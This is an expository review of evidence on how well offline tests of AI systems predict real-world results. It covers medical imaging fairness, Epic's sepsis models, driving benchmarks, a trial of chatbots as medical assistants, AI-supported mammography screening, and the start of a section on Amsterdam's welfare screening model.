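Two examples cannot show how often fairness fails to carry over to new hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They trained each model to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any finding. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. They compared the oldest adults with the youngest, Black patients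 with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

They measured overall performance with the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In all 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere.

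Fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between the age gap in Boston and the age gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs. But the correlation for the gap by sex and race was −0.50 for a collapsed lung, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another 3. Only the Boston and California data recorded race, so the results on race come from a single new hospital.

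Simple arithmetic shows why a small original gap is not enough:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate.

In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a model in California and tested it in Boston. In California, the rates at which it wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

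A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the places that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, using only models whose overall performance in Boston was close to the best. They judged each rule by how much the chosen model's gap at the new sites exceeded the smallest gap any model achieved there. On average over 42 test settings, choosing the model whose internal features were least useful for predicting patients' age, sex or race worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers measured this by freezing each model's features and training a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them.

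The evidence for this rule is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The reported p-value is about 10⁻⁹³, far smaller than the test could produce from 42 settings, so the calculation apparently counted resampled copies of the data as new observations. The settings also overlap because they share five collections.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that if the new data have the same distribution as the training data, removing information about patients' groups either makes no difference to what the model learns or discards something useful. Removing that information can improve predictions only if it is misleading in the training data but not when the model is used.

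They then added artificial biases to five sets of medical images and tested the models on unbiased images. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how the disease looked in that group and group membership was easy to detect from the images. It gave little or no benefit when the bias came from different disease rates or wrong labels. When group membership was hard to detect, it reduced accuracy for both groups. A developer could use Yang and colleagues' rule to pick candidate models, but would still need to test them at outside hospitals.

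### Which groups a fairness method should use

Many methods for making a model fairer require the developer to divide the training data into groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that the obvious choice, the groups between which the developer has seen a gap, can make matters worse.

The experiment was based on a real chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Earlier researchers had balanced the numbers of men and women in the training data, but this did not help. The model had learned to treat chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and the drains and wires appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images.

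Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem with pacemakers. In their training images, the presence of a pacemaker matched the presence of fluid around the lungs in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test images, the two were unrelated. They built equivalent problems from images of digits, photographs of celebrities and online comments, with other characteristics replacing sex and pacemakers. The table gives averages over all four datasets and two methods that give more weight to small or badly served groups.

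| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by sex failed because the training data already contained equal numbers of men and women. Rebalancing by sex left pacemaker and diagnosis matched in 87.5% of images, so the model could still use the pacemaker to guess the diagnosis. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis gave more weight to images where the two did not match. Across all methods and datasets, grouping by sex or its equivalent reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

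The researchers created the bias themselves, so they knew its cause, which a hospital usually does not. They found that dividing the right groups more finely did little harm, and that the reweighting methods still worked when some group labels were wrong. Using random groups generally made models worse. A developer who sees a gap between men and women should therefore look for its cause before deciding which groups to rebalance, and may do better to leave the model alone if they can't find one.

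### The Epic sepsis model, version 1

External validation can also reveal that a model performs worse overall. Researchers have repeatedly tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from the patient's record, and staff receive an alert if the score passes a cut-off. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

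Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, so its precision was 12%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors had already recognized many of the cases it caught, and only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time.

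Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a different definition of sepsis, and the study cannot separate their effects.

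A model can score well under Epic's definition by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. When another University of Michigan study tested the model using only data from before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, its accuracy fell to about 53%, HealthITAnalytics reported. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' concern about sepsis.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found a problem with timing, in a study of 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Of the 2,253 patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, half did so only after sepsis had begun. If an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within six hours, the model caught 15% of cases with a precision of 8%. If it counted when sepsis occurred at any time during the visit or hospital stay,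 the same alerts caught 41% of cases with a precision of 31%.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites with 922,754 patients, counting some people once for each hospital stay. The pooled AUROC, which estimates the average across sites, was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nine of the sites belonged to one hospital network and the other two results came from the University of Michigan, so the sites were not a random sample of hospitals. If they had been, a rough 95% range for the AUROC at the next hospital would be 0.50 to 0.79.

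Patel and colleagues also pooled results for other Epic models:

| What the model predicts | Sets of results | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in external studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 15 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 11 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 7 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
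| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported, while the model for missed appointments lost 0.15. A hospital therefore cannot correct Epic's figures by subtracting a standard amount. Some of the external studies covered only specific groups, such as patients with cancer or HIV, which may explain part of the losses.

### Version 2 at four health systems

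Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and lets each hospital system tune it on its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, using data collected just after each system introduced it. They defined sepsis as a suspected infection, shown by orders for cultures and antibiotics, plus a set amount of decline in organ function. To compare the health systems, they chose a cut-off for each that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

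| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

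Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2's results were also close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. One likely reason is that Epic had developed version 2 with the same kind of sepsis definition that the researchers used. Another is that each health system had tuned the model locally, so the study tested Epic's procedure for adapting the model rather than a single fixed model at four sites.

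Performance still varied widely. Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, which needed a cut-off of 14. The AUROC was also a poor guide to how many alerts would be wrong. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model detects sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital. This would help explain the lower AUROC at the two systems that treat the most complex cases.

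The analysis left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a cut-off that caught 60% of the rest would have caught only 42% of all cases.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86, so it can perform similarly in at least one new health system without tuning.

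Both studies also compared groups of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported the AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. But the AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so groups with similar AUROCs can have different error rates at the same cut-off. Tuttle and colleagues found that, with a cut-off of 25 for all patients, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. It wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

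### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A patient who stays for three days receives almost 300 sepsis scores. Evaluators can reduce these to one result per patient by checking whether any score passed the cut-off before sepsis began. They can also treat each score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as eight hours.

Evaluating a model per patient or per prediction can give very different results. Suppose a patient triggers alerts for ten hours on Monday and again on Friday, two hours before developing sepsis. Per-patient evaluation counts this as one success, while per-prediction evaluation with an eight-hour window counts all 40 of Monday's high scores as false positives. If another patient has high scores for ten hours and never develops sepsis, that is one false positive per patient but 40 per prediction.

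Tuttle and colleagues scored the same hospitalizations both ways:

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

They argue that scoring per patient overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, their version used only the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. The median length of those stays was about 5 hours, compared with nearly 7 days for patients with sepsis, which left less time for a false alarm.

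Scoring per prediction has its own problems, because the result depends on the time window and on how evaluators combine the scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored each prediction, with a 12-hour window, and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85, far above 0.62. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, and so may the method of Tuttle and colleagues, who calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Sepsis and high model scores were both most common early in the stay. This pattern raises the AUROC when evaluators pool all the hours, but not when they compare patients within the same hour.

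The better method depends on what staff will do with the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital needs to know how many people on the list will develop sepsis. If a nurse has to examine the patient immediately after each alert, the hospital needs to know how often sepsis follows soon afterwards. In the four health systems, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one followed by sepsis at any point in the stay.

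Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm could mute the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital that validates the model without its muting rule is therefore not testing the system its staff will use.

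### Accuracy when doctors can see the alerts

A model that is already in use is also harder to test because its alerts can affect the outcomes used to judge it. At the four health systems, doctors could see version 2's alerts, which may have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert could make itself more likely to be counted as correct. But if early treatment prevented organ failure, the patient would not meet the definition, and the alert would be counted as false.

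Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded sepsis rate stayed about the same after version 2 arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two effects could have cancelled out, and the systems had already been using version 1 alerts. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because the hospitals they studied were still hiding the scores from clinical staff.

Even an accurately measured AUROC does not show whether the model helps anyone. To test whether version 2 could detect sepsis before doctors suspected it, Wong, Currey and colleagues cut off each patient's record at the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For cases that the model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the health system.

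Those hours benefit a patient only if a clinician sees the alert, takes it seriously even though 74% to 87% of flagged patients do not have sepsis, and starts treatment sooner because of it. None of these studies measured whether the alerts changed treatment or reduced deaths. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors receive the alerts with similar patients whose doctors do not.

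## Closed-loop driving tests and randomized trials with people

An alert that prompts a doctor to order a test changes the patient's record and therefore the model's next score. Stored records show only what followed the decisions people made, not what would have followed different ones.

In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs change the inputs it receives next. Driving researchers call a test on stored data open-loop, because the system's outputs don't affect the next input. They can compare the two kinds of test safely by running the closed-loop test in a simulator. When the system's outputs go to people, the comparison usually requires a trial with real people, because simulated people may not react as real ones would.

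### How a small steering error grows

Suppose a model drives at 10 meters per second (36 km/h) and steers half a degree too far to the left. In an open-loop test, every image comes from a recording of a human driver's trip, so the car stays in the middle of the lane regardless of how the model steers. The evaluator records an error of half a degree for each image, and the average over the recording is also half a degree.

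In a closed-loop test, the car turns. If the steering error is δ (in radians), the speed is v and the distance between the axles is L, then after t seconds the car is off its path by about

y = v²δt² / (2L).

With 2.7 meters between the axles, the car is 16 cm off after one second, 65 cm after two and 2.6 meters after four, which is most of a lane. The camera now shows the road from an angle that is rare in recordings of good driving, so the model may make larger errors. A better model would steer back, but the open-loop test cannot measure this difference because it never moves the car off course. If the model instead alternated between half a degree left and half a degree right, its average absolute error would be the same, but the car would wobble slightly rather than drift steadily to one side.

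*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the worst case for a model that learns by imitating an expert. If the loss at each step is at most 1 and the model picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T arises because the model can make a mistake at any step, and the other because a mistake can increase the loss at every later step.

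If mistakes had no lasting effect, a model that makes ten decisions per second with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would average 0.1 mistakes in ten seconds and 0.2 in twenty. If the first mistake led to a mistake at every later step, the averages would be 4.9 and 18.8.

Measuring the error rate in the situations that the model itself gets into gives a better guarantee. If that rate is ε, and one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then the extra cost over a trip of length T is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the model behaves in situations that its own actions create, and how easily someone can recover from its mistakes.

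### Driving models with the same prediction error

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared offline error with simulated driving for 45 models. The models learned to predict the steering angle an automated expert would choose, while the expert supplied the throttle and brake. Each model then attempted 25 trips in a simulated town.

Two of the models had similar prediction errors, and a graph of their steering over time showed no obvious difference in quality. But one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. In a town that was not in the training data, another pair of models had the same mean squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

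The table shows the absolute correlation between each offline measure and the share of trips completed in the new town. Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the models that did worst on each offline measure, since a developer would already have rejected those.

| Offline measure | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, forward camera, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
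| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Share of images with an error above a set fraction of the correct angle | 0.64 |

Changing the test data helped most. The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled what a car would record after turning off course. The disturbances pushed the expert off its path, so the data also showed how it recovered. Both changes brought the test closer to the situations a model's own driving can lead to.

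Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether offline measures would identify the best driver when a developer varied one design choice at a time. Across 12 such comparisons, squared error identified the best driver 6 times and the last measure in the table did so 10 times. Choosing at random would have been right about 4 times. Two of the closed-loop measures, progress toward the destination and distance driven between infractions, had a correlation of only 0.44, so a developer also has to decide which aspect of driving matters.

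### Harder routes and uncertain predictions

Codevilla and colleagues used simple towns and left speed control to the expert. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km, with models that controlled speed as well as steering. The main outcome was the driving score, which multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

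The two measures that had reached correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 with completed trips in the earlier study reached only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Aich and colleagues think the earlier results were higher because the test was so simple. They suspected that models fail mainly in unusual situations, which make up a small part of any recording and barely affect an average. They therefore gave more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain:

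UWE = sum over t of β_t × average over i of [u_i^γ × L_t(a_i, â_i)].

UWE stands for uncertainty-weighted error, a_i is the expert's action in stored case i, and â_i is the model's. L_t is an ordinary measure of error, such as absolute error, and β_t is its weight in the total. The researchers calculated the uncertainty u_i by running the model several times on the same input, with random parts of the network switched off, and taking the variance of its predictions. The exponent γ controls how strongly uncertainty affects an error's weight. If γ is 1, an error in a case with a variance of 0.09 counts nine times as much as an equal error in a case with a variance of 0.01.

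UWE had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. The reported gain of over 13% is relative. When the researchers estimated uncertainty from several separately trained models, the correlation rose to 0.80. However, they had optimized the weights β, so some of the gain may come from fitting the measure to the models they were comparing. Many of the 82 models were versions of the same network, so they provide less evidence than 82 separate designs would. UWE also gives little weight to a mistake that a model makes in every run, because the variance is then low.

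Aich and colleagues then tested models on small real vehicles. Indoors, with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated better with every driving outcome than the other offline measures did. On a longer outdoor route with five turns and three crossing pedestrians, it best predicted whether the vehicle finished, but the plain average error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. These results are encouraging for small vehicles in low-risk settings, but full-sized cars in city traffic remain untested.

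### Short simulated rollouts

The benchmark NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, give a model the sensor data from one moment of a real trip and ask for a path for the next four seconds. Software moves a simulated car along this path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model receives no new images during the four seconds and cannot change its plan. The score is

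score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe distance in time from others, and C measures comfort. A path with 80% progress and full marks for everything else scores 0.92, even if the human driver took a different safe path. The same path scores 0 if the car causes a collision with a cyclist. Measures of distance from the human's path cannot distinguish these two cases.

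Most recorded driving is easy. A simulated car that kept its speed and direction scored 79% on the unfiltered recordings, while the human drivers scored 91%. After Dauner and colleagues removed trivial scenes and those with faulty labels, the simulated car scored 22% and the humans 95%. The team also compared 151 planning programs in NAVSIM and in 15-second closed-loop simulations. For every type of program, the NAVSIM score agreed better with closed-loop results than an older score based on distance from the human's path did. The agreement improved further when they shortened the closed-loop test to four seconds, which suggests that part of the remaining disagreement comes from what happens after the first four seconds.

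A newer version adds some of these later situations. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used software to prepare images from places where a car might be after four seconds, including up to two meters to either side of the human driver's path. The model plans again from each place, and the places nearest the end of its first plan count most toward the score. Across 83 planning programs, the added situations raised the correlation with closed-loop scores from 0.83 to 0.89. All the images are prepared beforehand, so the test still runs without a live simulator.

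*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results of eight complete driving systems on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. The systems' rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.90, though with eight systems the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The progress part of the NAVSIM score correlated at 0.83 with the closed-loop result, and the collision part at only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collisions, which left little variation to predict from.

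SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful, because the scoring rules they used for this comparison count slow driving separately. A benchmark that ranks systems accurately by overall driving score may still predict poorly which ones will hit people.

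Open-loop results predict closed-loop results better when a developer enlarges a single design. Researchers at the self-driving company Waymo trained models of one kind with increasing amounts of computing power (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). As computing power increased, open-loop error and failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell together. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found weaker agreement because they compared models that differed in many ways at once. However, a trip counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, made much more progress than the human driver, or made much less. The last two criteria measure how closely the car matches the human driver, as open-loop error also does.

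The problem also occurs with simulated robots. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) concerns robots that plan with a model of what their actions will do. In one version of a reaching task, an adjustment increased both the model's average error over five steps and the robot's success rate.

### Language models as medical assistants

A conversation with a chatbot is also a loop, because what the chatbot asks affects what the user says next, and the user decides what to do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of this loop with 1,298 adults in the UK. They registered the design and main analysis in advance.

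Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Control participants could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each participant answered questions about up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group.

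The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In each group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If people using models named a relevant condition in one in three answers, the control group did so in about 47%.

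Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message to the model left out important details, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Participants were also barely better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, while participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were right.

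The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may explain some of the gap between models and people, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favors longer answers. But it cannot explain the gap for the course of action, where each answer was a single choice. On average, the models alone chose correctly in 56% of cases, and participants in all four groups did so in 43%.

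The participants were reading about invented patients. Real patients know more about how they feel, but they may be frightened. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. A model that asks better questions could reduce the first loss, but Bean, Payne and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical benchmarks will lead to better results with users.

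*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial with doctors that produced a similar pattern. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical training was therefore not enough for doctors using the model to match its accuracy.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

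Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% that human candidates need to pass. Across scenarios, these scores were largely unrelated to how well people using the models did. For some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

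Simulated users should be a better test because they take part in a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who consulted one of the three models and then answered the same questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57%, both higher than the rates for human participants.

The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people. For GPT-4o, a 30-percentage-point rise in simulated patients' scores went with a rise of about 10 points in human participants' scores. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores were unrelated to human participants' scores with all three models.

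In these comparisons, the tests poorly predicted which cases would cause trouble. The comparisons cannot show whether exams or simulated patients rank models correctly, because they included only three models and people did about equally well with each. Simulated patients might be better if they left out symptoms, asked leading questions and ignored advice as real people do, but developers would need data from human users to check them. Replaying real conversations with a new model uses messages that people wrote, but their later messages respond to the old model's replies.

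### A mammography trial in which the promise held

In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software sent examinations with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and that it also supported the radiologists' decisions.

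Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women after screening to find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The table combines their results with those of an earlier report from the same trial.

| | With AI | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
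| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that sensitivity was also higher with AI in every category of age and breast density. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71% with AI and 60% without.

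The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with care. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Apart from chance differences between the groups, most of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. Earlier detection may save lives in the first case but leads to unnecessary treatment in the second. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

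Earlier offline tests had been broadly right. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compares a commercial system with the first radiologist to read each mammogram, using stored images that included 1,254 cancers. At the same specificity, the system found 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist 68.6%. The system also gave its highest risk score to 40% of the interval cancers, which the original screening had missed. These results suggested that the software could replace one reader and flag some missed cancers.

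The offline results did not predict the size of the benefit. The Norwegian result implied up to 40% fewer interval cancers if radiologists acted on every high score, but the Swedish trial found 12% fewer. Performance in laboratory tests was even less realistic. In a reading test described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. At a specificity of 79%, real screening would recall about a fifth of healthy women.

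As with the sepsis model, a system's cut-off may need to change at a new site. Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 stored examinations from five British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran it at 12 sites without affecting care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the cut-off.

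### Why offline results may have carried over

Mammography software does not affect the images it examines, and trained staff take every image in much the same way. An offline test on consecutive screening examinations therefore uses nearly the same inputs as real screening. By contrast, a driving model's actions change its later inputs, and a chatbot's inputs depend on what an untrained person thinks worth mentioning.

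A radiologist can also correct mistakes more easily, by looking at the image and rejecting a false alarm, so one wrong output does limited damage. By contrast, a car that misses a turn may crash before anyone can intervene, and someone with no medical training has little basis for rejecting bad advice or recognizing the one good suggestion among several.

Neither condition guarantees success. Bean, Payne and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone did better. Interaction with AI can also improve doctors' results. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and can look again wherever the software marks a possible growth. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found precancerous growths in 55% of patients with this kind of software, compared with 40% without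 it.

Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis, for which his review includes only one trial. Detection tasks also fix the question and the possible answers in advance, so less information can get lost in conversation. With so few trials, it is hard to tell which of these differences matters most.

People can also change slowly in response to a system. In one study in Sánchez's review, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopy patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22% afterward. The study had no randomized control group, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, the harm would appear when the software failed or was unavailable, and even a trial comparing doctors with and without AI when it was first introduced would have missed it.

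## Live deployments: Amsterdam's welfare screening model and other documented cases

Even without a randomized trial, researchers can compare a system's offline results with its results after launch, but for some well-known failures in public services, no offline fairness results exist. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Researchers can find harm in such cases but cannot tell whether a fairness test would have predicted it.

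Amsterdam tested its welfare screening model, Smart Check, on past applications, corrected a bias it found, and then ran the model on live applications in 2023. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias and later ran tests that Lighthouse Reports had designed.

### The model and its data

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city projected that the model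 would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how each input affects the score. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) had said that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check's developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnicity, but the model still turned out to be biased.

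The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to investigators. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### A verdict that depended on the metric

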